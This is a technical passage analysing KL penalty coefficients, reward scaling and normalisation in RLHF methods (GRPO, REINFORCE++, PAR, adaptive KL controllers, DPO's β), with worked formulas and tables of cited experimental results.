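| Starting d | Reward gap | Annotators who prefer A, at s = 1 | λ·d at λ = 0.5 | Final odds of A, raw reward | Final odds of A, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
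| 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.05 | 1.5:1 | about 190:1 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 1 | 3,000:1 | about 190:1 |

The last column assumes groups of eight responses and plain gradient steps. As B becomes rare, most groups that contain it contain it only once, and its advantage is then −√7, whatever the reward gap. The penalty balances this at log-odds of roughly √7/λ, so a preference rate only slightly above 50% moves the policy as far as a nearly unanimous one. GRPO therefore discards the ratios between different prompts' reward gaps, even though the labels do determine those ratios.

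The usual objection to the division is that it amplifies noise. Suppose eight responses are equally good and their rewards differ only because of the reward model's random errors, which have a standard deviation of 0.01. GRPO scales these errors up to a standard deviation of 1, so they influence the policy as much as real differences do on another prompt. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose responses barely differ in reward.

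*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection and adds that the advantages "explode" when the standard deviation approaches zero. But the advantages are bounded, because no response in a group of k can be more than √(k − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.7 for four responses and 2.6 for eight. The real problem is that normalising can amplify small differences in reward without limit.

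The objection has good replies. Razin and colleagues showed that a small reward variance slows training. Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning on prompts where the differences are small but real. The division also causes less trouble when a program marks each answer right or wrong. With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is either zero, and the group has no effect on the reward term, or between 0.33 and 0.5. The weights of groups with a nonzero deviation therefore differ by a factor of at most about 1.5. The standard deviation of a learned reward has no such lower limit, so the objection is stronger in RLHF than in training on checkable problems.

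The limit of √(k − 1) also protects against extreme rewards. If one of four responses exploits an error in the reward model and gets a reward of 100 while the others get 0, its advantage is 1.7, the same as if it had received a reward of 1.

### One deviation for the whole batch

Hu and colleagues propose dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more, so that a prompt with small reward gaps keeps its small influence. They describe two versions that treat reward scale very differently.

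The basic version of REINFORCE++ samples one response per prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from its reward and then whitens the result over the batch. Whitening rescales the reward and the penalty together, so multiplying the rewards by c still has the same effect as dividing λ by c.

Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues report that the basic version works best with symmetric rewards, such as −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, instead of 0 and 1. Whitening cancels the shift between these two schemes, so they differ only in the ratio of reward to penalty. The symmetric scheme doubles the gap between the two rewards, which is equivalent to halving λ.

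The other version, REINFORCE++ with baseline, samples several responses per prompt, subtracts each prompt's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation, D. Because the KL penalty is a separate term, multiplying every reward by the same factor no longer has any effect. Differences in reward scale between prompts remain, since every prompt has the same effective KL coefficient, λ·D. This coefficient still changes during training. As the policy settles on a few responses, the rewards for each prompt become more alike, so D falls and the penalty weakens relative to the raw reward.

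The theoretical argument for batch-wide division is weaker than it looks. Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate of how far a response's true reward lies above the average, because an extreme reward also increases the standard deviation that divides it. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes this effect negligible, but the result still estimates the true advantage divided by a constant, so it is unbiased only up to scale. The same effect also protects GRPO against outliers, because it limits how large an advantage one extreme reward can produce. In a batch of 1,024, a single extreme reward can lie 32 standard deviations from the mean, so batch-wide division needs clipping more than GRPO does.

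In their chatbot experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model on a learned reward. The basic version of their method scored 46.7 on Arena-Hard with one response per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster, which they interpret as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. But the two methods apply λ to different quantities, so the faster rise may instead reflect a weaker penalty in GRPO.

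The baseline version did slightly better than GRPO at solving mathematics problems with Python tools, averaging 24.1% against 22.6% across five benchmarks, though GRPO was ahead on one. Hu and colleagues also cite a large study by Khatri and colleagues, which found batch-wide division slightly better than division by prompt. Both results support a modest preference for batch-wide division on reasoning tasks, but neither study tested what happens when the scale of a learned reward changes.

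The table compares the linear methods. "No effect" leaves aside the tiny constants that the code adds to the divisor.

| Method | Effect of multiplying every reward by c | What the KL penalty is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| standardising on a calibration set, then subtracting the penalty | no effect | the spread of rewards in the calibration set |
| dividing by a running standard deviation, then subtracting the penalty | no effect | the spread of all rewards so far |
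| whitening rewards or advantages that include the penalty | same as dividing λ by c | the raw reward |
| GRPO with a separate penalty | no effect | the spread for each prompt |
| REINFORCE++, basic version | same as dividing λ by c | the raw reward |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | no effect | the spread within prompts, over the batch |

### Turning the reward into a probability

Apart from clipping, these methods leave the highest-scoring response as far ahead of the others as before, relative to the other gaps for the same prompt. A bad response with a hugely inflated reward therefore remains just as attractive. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a transformation that flattens out at the top. Preference As Reward (PAR) replaces the reward r with

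σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. With several reference responses, PAR averages the results.

Under the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1, this number is the probability that annotators would prefer the new response to the reference response. If the reference responses come from the reference policy, the policy's average reward is its predicted win rate against the policy it started from. This gives λ a meaning that doesn't depend on the reward model's units. At λ = 0.1, each nat of KL divergence must raise the win rate by at least ten percentage points.

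Fu and colleagues give two reasons for using a sigmoid. Very large rewards make the value function harder to train, so the reward should have an upper limit. They also found low rewards safer to optimise than high ones, so the curve should rise steeply at first and then level off. It is steepest where r equals r_ref, which is roughly where training starts.

In the earlier example of overoptimisation, the rare bad response C gets the highest reward. With one A and one B as reference responses, PAR turns the rewards of A, B and C from ln 9, 0 and 5 into 0.70, 0.30 and 0.97. The limit shrinks C's lead over A from 1.3 times the gap between A and B to 0.7 times that gap. In the table, λ is set so that the odds of A against B are the same in every row.

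| Odds of A against B | Share of C with the raw reward | Share of C with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 81:1 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 729:1 | 47% | 1.6% |
| 6,561:1 | 94% | 7% |

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had proposed a related transformation in 2024, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. It is the logarithm of the same probability, log σ(r − r_ref), which has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. Its slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the predicted probability that annotators would prefer the reference response, so improving the worst answers raises the transformed reward most. At five points below the reference, the slope is 0.99, compared with 0.007 for the plain sigmoid, where a slight improvement to a very poor answer barely changes the transformed reward.

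The logarithm also gives the optimal policy a simple form. Putting the transformed reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·σ(r − r_ref)^(1/λ).

At λ = 1, this is the distribution produced by sampling responses from the reference policy and keeping those that win one comparison with the reference response. At λ = 0.1, a response has to win ten independent comparisons. Adding the log-sigmoids of two reward models, say for helpfulness and harmlessness, similarly multiplies the two probabilities. A response then needs a good chance of winning both comparisons, so a very high helpfulness score can't make up for a harmful answer.

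### Results for bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, using PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of the model before PPO. The table gives the length-controlled win rates after one epoch and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

| Reward used in PPO | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
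|---|---|---|
| raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| clipped to one running deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Every method produced a good policy at some point, and the differences between the best checkpoints are small. PAR's final checkpoint scored higher than its supposed best, so a gap of a point or two could easily be chance. PAR's advantage is that the policy was still good at the end of the epoch, which gives developers more time to stop training. PAR also kept the policy good through a second epoch, whereas rescaling the reward to the range from 0 to 1 did so only through the first.

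Clipping failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise as the policy finds responses with higher rewards. Fu and colleagues observed that overoptimisation set in when the proxy reward reached about 6. Moving limits don't keep the reward below any fixed value, but a fixed ceiling did help.

These results don't separate the effect of the curve's shape from the effect of the reward's size. PAR's slope is never more than 1/4, so near the start of training it shrinks reward gaps at least fourfold. Linearly rescaling the reward to between 0 and 1 worked nearly as well for one epoch, and raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 with the untransformed reward also raised the win rate. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stricter effective KL penalty, and a fair comparison would tune λ separately for each method.

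The paper's theorems don't settle the question either. One limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards, but this limit is infinite at γ = 1, the value Huang and colleagues used. Another shows that σ(r − r_ref) gives less noisy updates than any other reward with the same average, such as a random win or loss with σ(r − r_ref) as the probability of winning. It doesn't compare the sigmoid with rewards that have a different average, such as the raw reward or its log-sigmoid.

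The choice mattered much less with GRPO. GRPO cancels linear rescaling, and PAR did only slightly better than the raw reward late in training. Fu and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with GRPO and suggest that training was more stable because GRPO has no value function. GRPO also limits the advantage of any single response, which may have helped.

### A sigmoid depends on the scale of its input

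PAR's output always lies between 0 and 1, but the shape of its curve depends on the scale of the raw reward. The table shows the effect of multiplying raw rewards by a factor c before applying PAR. It lists how much reward a policy gains when a response's original raw reward rises from equal to the reference's to one point above it, and then from one point above to three.

| c | Gain from 0 to 1 | Gain from 1 to 3 |
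|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |

When c is small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the second improvement is worth twice as much as the first and extreme rewards keep their influence. When c is large, the sigmoid is almost a step, so a response earns 1 for beating the reference by any margin and nothing for further improvement. Developers can undo a change of scale in a linear reward by changing λ, but they can't do this with the sigmoid, because λ multiplies both gains by the same factor in the exponent and doesn't change their ratio.

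Adding a constant to the reward also matters once the reward is passed through a sigmoid, although it made no difference to the optimal policy before. Fu and colleagues tried σ(3(x − 3)), where x is r − r_ref. Its slope at x = 0 is nearly 700 times smaller than that of σ(x), and the policy improved slowly at first and overoptimised later. Preference labels don't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, but subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt cancels it. This helps explain why one reference response was enough in their experiments, while a sigmoid without a reference did much worse.

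PAR doesn't correct the scale in the same way. Its output is a true probability only if the reward gaps have the right size for s = 1, which developers can check on held-out comparisons. The higher-scoring response should win about 88% of pairs with a gap of 2. If it doesn't, developers can divide the rewards by the number that makes the predictions fit best, then apply the sigmoid. This works only where the responses in the comparisons resemble the policy's. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the predicted win rate matched the win rate from DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, but beyond that the judged win rate fell.

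Even with a well-calibrated sigmoid, developers still have to choose λ. In the example with response C, that response makes up 0.3% of the optimal policy's responses at λ = 0.1, 60% at λ = 0.03 and almost all of them at λ = 0.01.

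## Can a target for the policy's drift replace a fixed KL coefficient?

A fixed KL coefficient sets how much reward each nat of drift must add. Developers can instead decide how far the policy may drift and let λ adjust. They choose a limit κ and look for the policy that maximises

E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c doesn't change which policy is best within the limit on drift. The limit doesn't depend on the reward, so the same policies satisfy it. Each policy's average reward is multiplied by c, so their ranking stays the same.

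The coefficient λ remains as the multiplier that enforces the limit. The solution is still π_ref·exp(r/λ)/Z, with λ set so that the KL divergence equals κ. This policy depends only on r/λ, so if the rewards grow by a factor of c, λ must grow by the same factor to keep the KL divergence at κ. In the running example, the optimal policy at λ = 1 picks A 90% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. The table compares a target of 0.37 nats with a fixed λ.

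| Reward multiplied by | λ needed for 0.37 nats | Probability of A with the target | Probability of A at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | almost 1 |

Once λ has adjusted, the whole objective is c times as large, which Adam mostly cancels, apart from the effect on PPO's value function.

The drawback is that the policy drifts just as far for a weak preference as for a strong one. Suppose only 51% of annotators prefer A, so the gap at s = 1 is 0.04. With λ fixed at 1, the policy picks A 51% of the time. A target of 0.37 nats lowers λ to about 0.018, and the policy again picks A 90% of the time. The best argument for accepting this is Gao and colleagues' finding that the ground-truth reward depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the λ used.

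### Steering λ towards a KL target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a controller for this purpose. They had noticed that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore measured the KL divergence during training and updated λ by the rule

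e = (KL − κ)/κ, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

λ_new = λ·(1 + 0.1·e).

If the KL divergence is 10% above the target, the KL coefficient λ rises by 1%. The limit on the error e keeps each update from changing λ by more than 2%. If the rewards are ten times larger than expected, λ has to grow tenfold, which takes at least 117 updates. The paper's runs had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 updates, one per batch.

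The controller stops changing λ only when the KL divergence equals κ, so the reward scale doesn't affect where the KL divergence settles. But if λ starts far too low for the reward scale, the policy may overshoot the target before λ catches up. λ then keeps rising until the KL divergence has come back down, and by then λ may be too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run that fits this pattern. With an adaptive controller that started at λ = 0.05, PPO's reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

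Engineers often handle overshoot with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Responding to the rate of change lets the controller reduce its correction before it reaches the target. *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) used one while training an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition. The target was an average KL divergence of 0.15 nats per token, within a range of 0.10 to 0.20.

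A per-token target allows more total drift in longer responses. At 0.15 nats per token, a 200-token response can accumulate 30 nats. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for a whole 24-token continuation, or 0.33 nats per token. Comparing a per-token target with a whole-response target therefore requires knowing the response length.

Zhou reports that the KL divergence rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed when the agent trained without its safety controls. This result supports limiting drift, but it doesn't show how the controller compares with a well-chosen fixed λ. In the agent's final training stage, the reference is a slowly updated average of the policy, so the target limits how fast the policy moves, but the total drift from the original model can keep growing.

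### Targets for entropy and reward

In soft actor-critic, where λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, the best value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) therefore sets a minimum for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and adjusts λ to meet it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual loss for λ as

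J(λ) = E[−λ·(log π(a|s) + H)],

where a is the action, s here is the state and H is the target entropy. The average of −log π is the policy's actual entropy, so the loss equals λ·(entropy − H). Gradient descent on this loss lowers λ when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which applies the method to an underwater vehicle, concludes that the reward scale no longer needs tuning. This is true of the value at which λ settles, but not of the time λ takes to reach it. The size of a plain gradient step in λ depends on the entropy error, not the reward, so if rewards are 100 times larger, λ must move 100 times as far at the same speed. Ziegler and colleagues' rule avoids most of this delay by changing λ in proportion to its current value,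 and many versions of soft actor-critic do the same by adjusting ln λ.

Developers also have to choose H, and the textbook suggests a more cautious target where safety matters. For language models, a minimum entropy is a poor substitute for a KL target because a policy can meet it by generating varied nonsense instead of staying close to the reference.

Constrained RLHF limits the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combine several reward models, each useful only up to a threshold score. Their method weights each reward with a Lagrange multiplier, like λ in the KL problem, which changes during training so that the policy approaches the threshold without passing it. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the thresholds depend strongly on how correlated the reward models are, so measuring each threshold separately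 is risky. They also propose a search that finds the thresholds within a single training run.

These thresholds are in units of reward, so they change with the reward scale, and finding them requires some measure of the ground truth. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method for a single reward model and found the threshold by training policies without a KL penalty and scoring them with a second, more trusted model. The original method used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1, but this made them react too slowly, so the reimplementation clipped them instead.

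Other methods constrain one or more rewards and keep the KL coefficient λ fixed. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the policy maximises a safety score while keeping an average helpfulness score above −0.647. The initial policy missed this limit by 0.239. The trained policy missed it by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on the test data. If the helpfulness scores and their limit both doubled, the constraint's multiplier would halve and the policy would stay the same. Doubling the safety scores would still change the policy, because the KL coefficient is fixed at 0.3. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also adapts the weights of the constrained rewards but not the KL coefficient.

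A learned reward can also come from comparing two versions of a teacher model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards a student model for choosing tokens that the teacher favours more after its own training than before. This reward includes the teacher's unknown KL coefficient, so no single student coefficient can suit every teacher. The method instead adjusts the student's coefficient according to whether the average reward is positive or negative. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change that sign, but the method doesn't target a particular KL divergence.

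### A separate budget for each starting point

All these controllers adjust λ gradually. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead calculate it separately for each group of samples. Their method trains a language model on a single scientific or engineering problem to find one excellent solution. At each step the model produces 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, and all the attempts in a group build on the same earlier solution. Within a group, an attempt with reward r gets a weight proportional to exp(r/λ). The method chooses λ so that the KL divergence between these weights and equal weights is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Giving equal weight to half the attempts and none to the rest would produce the same divergence.

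A bisection search finds the right value of 1/λ by repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The search gives 1/λ ≈ 1.45, and the attempts get about 1%, 4%, 18% and 77% of the weight. Multiplying the rewards by 10 lowers 1/λ to 0.145 and leaves the weights unchanged.

The method's rewards have very different units from task to task. In one mathematics problem, the reward is 1 divided by an upper bound of about 0.38, or roughly 2.6, while good programs in an algorithm contest score over 560,000. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found a constant λ hard to set across such tasks, but they used the same budget of ln 2 for all of them.

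The budget applies to a single update, relative to the current policy, so it doesn't limit the total drift over 50 training steps. To limit that, the method uses an ordinary penalty on drift from the initial model, with a fixed coefficient. The coefficient was 0.1 for almost all the tasks and 0.01 for algorithm design, so it still needed some tuning.

### Changing the strength after training

Developers can also correct a poor choice of λ without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the exact solution. If π is the optimal policy for λ, then the optimal policy for λ/w is proportional to

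π_ref·(π/π_ref)^w.

The ratio π/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/λ). Raising it to the power w makes it proportional to exp(w·r/λ), which has the same effect as multiplying every reward by w. In the running example, the trained policy has odds of 9:1 for A. Setting w = 2 changes the odds to 81:1, and w = 0.5 changes them to 3:1, as retraining with the scaled rewards would.

Computing this for a whole response would require a sum over every possible text, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. Both models score the possible next tokens, and the method samples from

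softmax(w·h + (1 − w)·h_ref),

where h and h_ref are the raw scores from the trained and reference models, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. At w = 0 this is the reference policy, and at w = 1 it is the trained policy.

The token-by-token version is only approximate because it ignores how much the quality of later text can vary. Suppose a response can start with X or Y, which the reference policy picks equally often. After Y, exp(r/λ) is always 5. After X, it is 9 or 1 with equal probability under the reference policy, which also averages 5, so the trained policy still picks X half the time. At w = 2, the exact solution weights X and Y by the averages of the squares, which are 41 and 25, so it picks X 62% of the time, while the approximation still picks X 50% of the time.

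Liu and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, dialogue and reducing false statements, and report that the adjusted models behaved very similarly to models retrained with the corresponding λ. In one example, they asked a 7-billion-parameter chatbot how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at w = 0 and a firm warning at w = 1, but its answer began to lose coherence at w = 10. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the models' weights avoids this but works less well. Liu and colleagues recommend using the method to find promising values of λ, then retraining only at those values.

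Real policies rarely reach the exact optimum, so w may not correspond to any particular λ. Developers can still choose w by testing the output, and searching over w takes far less compute than searching over training runs. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same formula to vary β between comparisons.

### The choices that remain

Each method replaces a choice of λ with at least one other choice.

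| Method | Quantity held near a chosen value | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | KL divergence from the reference, per response | target, gain, starting λ |
| Zhou | KL divergence per token | target range, three gains |
| soft actor-critic | entropy | target entropy, learning rate for λ |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | each reward | thresholds, or the settings of the search for them |
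| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | KL divergence of each group's weights from equal weights | budget, separate KL coefficient |

Even the starting value of λ can need tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive KL controller but searched for a starting λ between 0.2 and 0.4. It also discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

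A target in nats should carry over between reward models better than λ does, since it doesn't depend on their units. The best target still depends on how accurate the reward model is. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a target up to four times too large or too small keeps over 60% of the possible gain, so moderate errors are tolerable. Developers need some ground-truth measurements to know whether their target is within that range.

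A single target also doesn't control how the drift is divided among prompts. Suppose two prompts each have responses A and B, which the reference policy produces equally often, and A's reward exceeds B's by 0.2 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. If the KL divergence must average 0.30 nats over the two prompts, λ is about 1. The policy then picks A 55% of the time on the first prompt and 98% on the second, and the second prompt accounts for 99% of the drift. This split is sensible if the gaps in reward reflect how much people care, but harmful if the second gap is large only because more careful annotators labelled that prompt. A separate target of 0.30 nats for each prompt would ignore the size of the gaps. The policy would pick A 87% of the time on both, even though annotators barely prefer it on the first.

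Policies with the same KL divergence can also behave very differently. In the earlier example of overoptimisation, the reference policy produces a bad response, C, once in 10,000 samples. A policy that picks A 90% of the time and B 10% has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. So does a policy that keeps A and B equally common but produces C about once in 15 responses. A controller that measures only the KL divergence can't distinguish between these policies.

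### When the penalty matters little

With a learned reward, the evidence suggests that training works worse without a penalty, so developers still need either λ or a target. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, measured how human ratings varied with λ. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty was needed even though the developers also mixed ordinary text prediction into the training, which itself discourages drift.

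Results differ when a program checks the answers. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with three values of λ. On the MATH benchmark, the model's first attempt was right 77.2% of the time at λ = 0, 76.8% at 0.0005 and 76.3% at 0.001. The model also did slightly better at λ = 0 on the other four benchmarks. But the range of λ is narrow. With rewards of 0 and 1, the exact solution at λ = 0.001 already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so all three settings have practically the same optimum. Their method also learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely, which they believe reduces the need for a penalty. Even so, performance at λ = 0 declined noticeably in long runs.

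*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion for another task with rule-based rewards. It used GRPO to train a model to find the right button or field in a screenshot. The reward combined a score for the answer's format with a score of 1 if the chosen point was inside the target and 0 otherwise. Some runs multiplied the KL coefficient λ by an "adversarial" factor, which is the response's reward divided by the maximum reward.

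| λ | Adversarial factor | Accuracy on ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | no | 83.4% |
| 0 | no | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | no | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | yes | 77.5% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that GRPO is sensitive to the strength of the penalty. However, the last run scored 7.2 points below the run with no penalty, even though its own penalty was almost zero because the factor never exceeds 1. A penalty that small is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance variation between runs is a more likely cause, and could also explain the smaller differences in the table. Increasing the number of responses sampled per prompt from six to eight also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, which suggests that training was generally unstable.

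The choice of λ should still matter less when a checker gives rewards of 0 and 1 than when the reward is learned. The checker's rewards have the same scale in every run, so a λ that worked once is likely to work again. A checker also makes fewer errors than a learned reward, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy", so the penalty has less to guard against, although a policy may still find ways to fool the checker.

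The exact solution also drifts less with a 0-or-1 reward than with a learned one. As the KL coefficient λ approaches zero, the solution for a 0-or-1 reward approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, the KL divergence is −ln p, or about 2 nats for a problem it solves 14% of the time. With a learned reward, the solution approaches a policy that always gives the single highest-scoring response, and its KL divergence may be hundreds of nats.

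Without a KL penalty, nothing steers training towards the policy closest to the original model among those that always answer correctly. The model may settle on a few familiar methods and lose others. Xu and colleagues measured this by giving each model 256 attempts per problem. The original model solved 96.7% of the MATH problems at least once, compared with 94.8% after PPO and 94.7% after GRPO, although both improved first-attempt accuracy.

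## What does the coefficient β do in direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a single scale setting, β. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(β·Δ), where the log-ratio margin Δ measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual interpretation of β, which is that a low value allows large changes to the policy and a high value keeps it close to the reference.

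This reading describes the optimum. In the running example, where 90% of annotators prefer A to B, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the best-fitting margin from 22 to 220. But β also affects how fast the policy moves towards the optimum, so with a very small β, training can end with the policy almost where it started.

Changing β by a factor of two to five moved win rates by 9 to 14 percentage points in later experiments, although Rafailov and colleagues had presented DPO as a method that needs little tuning.

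### How β sets the step size

Gradient descent changes the policy in proportion to the slope of the loss. For one comparison, the slope with respect to Δ is

−β·σ(−β·Δ).

The term σ(−β·Δ) is the predicted probability that the annotator would have picked the other response. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so Δ is zero and this probability is 1/2. It shrinks as Δ grows. The factor β in front comes from differentiating β·Δ. The initial slope is therefore −β/2, so a β ten times smaller makes the first steps ten times smaller.

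Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, using HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons. As β varied twentyfold, the first measured gradient divided by β stayed the same to within about 2%. The same factor appears in most variants of DPO, including one that replaces the logistic curve with Thurstone's.

β determines how large a margin best fits the preference labels, and it also multiplies the step size. Lowering β therefore moves the optimum further from the starting policy and slows the approach to it.

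### The dead zone and the peak

To model the end of training, Kruzhilov assumes that the policy stops moving once the size of the slope falls to a tolerance t. The tolerance stands for the combined effect of noisy updates, a shrinking learning rate and a limited number of steps. Training then stops where β·σ(−β·Δ) = t. Since σ(−β·Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(β·Δ)), this means e^(β·Δ) = β/t − 1, and the margin is

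Δ = (1/β)·ln(β/t − 1).

The slope is steepest at the start, where its size is β/2. If β is at most 2t, where t is the tolerance, the slope is already within the tolerance at the start and the policy doesn't move. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone. As β increases beyond this range, the margin rises to a peak and then declines.

The margin peaks where its derivative with respect to β is zero. With v = β/t − 1, this condition becomes ln v = 1 + 1/v, which holds only at v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6t, where the margin is 1/(v·t), or about 0.28/t.

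With t = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.0028. The table gives the margin for four values of β.

| β | Size of the initial slope | β/t − 1 | Margin where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.67 | 0, because the slope starts below t |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 2.33 | 424 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 15.7 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 165.7 | 51 |

Even above the peak, the margin isn't inversely proportional to β. Raising β tenfold from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the margin only about fivefold.

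The formula applies to a pair with one label. If annotators split 90 to 10 on a pair, the average slope has size β·(0.9 − σ(β·Δ)). The same stopping rule then gives a slightly wider dead zone, up to β = 2.5t, and a peak at about β = 5.4t.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on about 36,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons at 14 values of β. Each run lasted six epochs and used the same learning rate with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps in proportion to the gradient. The table compares some of the results with the margins the formula predicts at t = 0.0006.

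| β | Predicted margin | Average measured margin | KL divergence per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

Below the peak, the usual reading fails. Halving β from 0.002 to 0.001 cut the drift by more than half instead of increasing it.

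Kruzhilov estimated t from this sweep, so the position of the peak is not an independent test of the formula. The shape of the curve is better evidence, because the predicted margins from β = 0.002 to 0.075 are all about three to four times too large and therefore rise and fall in roughly the right proportions.

The results fit the predicted dead zone less well. At β = 0.001, which is inside that zone, the policy drifted further than at β = 0.02, where the KL divergence was 0.29 nats per token. Kruzhilov suggests that random updates can still move the policy inside the dead zone.

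A sharp tolerance may also be too crude. If the policy instead keeps following the slope until training ends after a fixed time, and the link between parameters and margin stays constant, the margin still rises and then falls as β increases, but it has no dead zone. With the peak in the observed place, this version predicts that the margin at β = 0.001 is 67% of the highest one. The tolerance version predicts 0%, and the measured figure is 18%.

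The non-monotonic part of the sweep also lies outside the range most developers would want. A KL divergence of 1 nat per token is nearly seven times the target Zhou set for an agent answering questions about images, and it adds up to 200 nats over a 200-token response. From β = 0.003 upwards, every increase in β reduced the drift. The usual reading is therefore correct about the direction at common settings such as 0.01 and 0.1, but it misleads developers who keep lowering β to make the policy move more.

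### Why the effect is weaker with AdamW

Most developers train with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay. Like Adam, it cancels most of the effect of the β in front of the DPO slope, because that β multiplies the whole gradient. If the gradient is β·h, the step is proportional to

(average of h)/(typical size of h + ε/β),

where ε is the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. The step size depends on β only when ε/β is large enough to matter.

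Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate the β at which this term halves the step. At the start of training, this β was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. Both values fell as the gradients grew. In AdamW runs with Qwen3-4B, the policy barely changed at β = 10⁻⁶ or below but clearly learned at 10⁻³.

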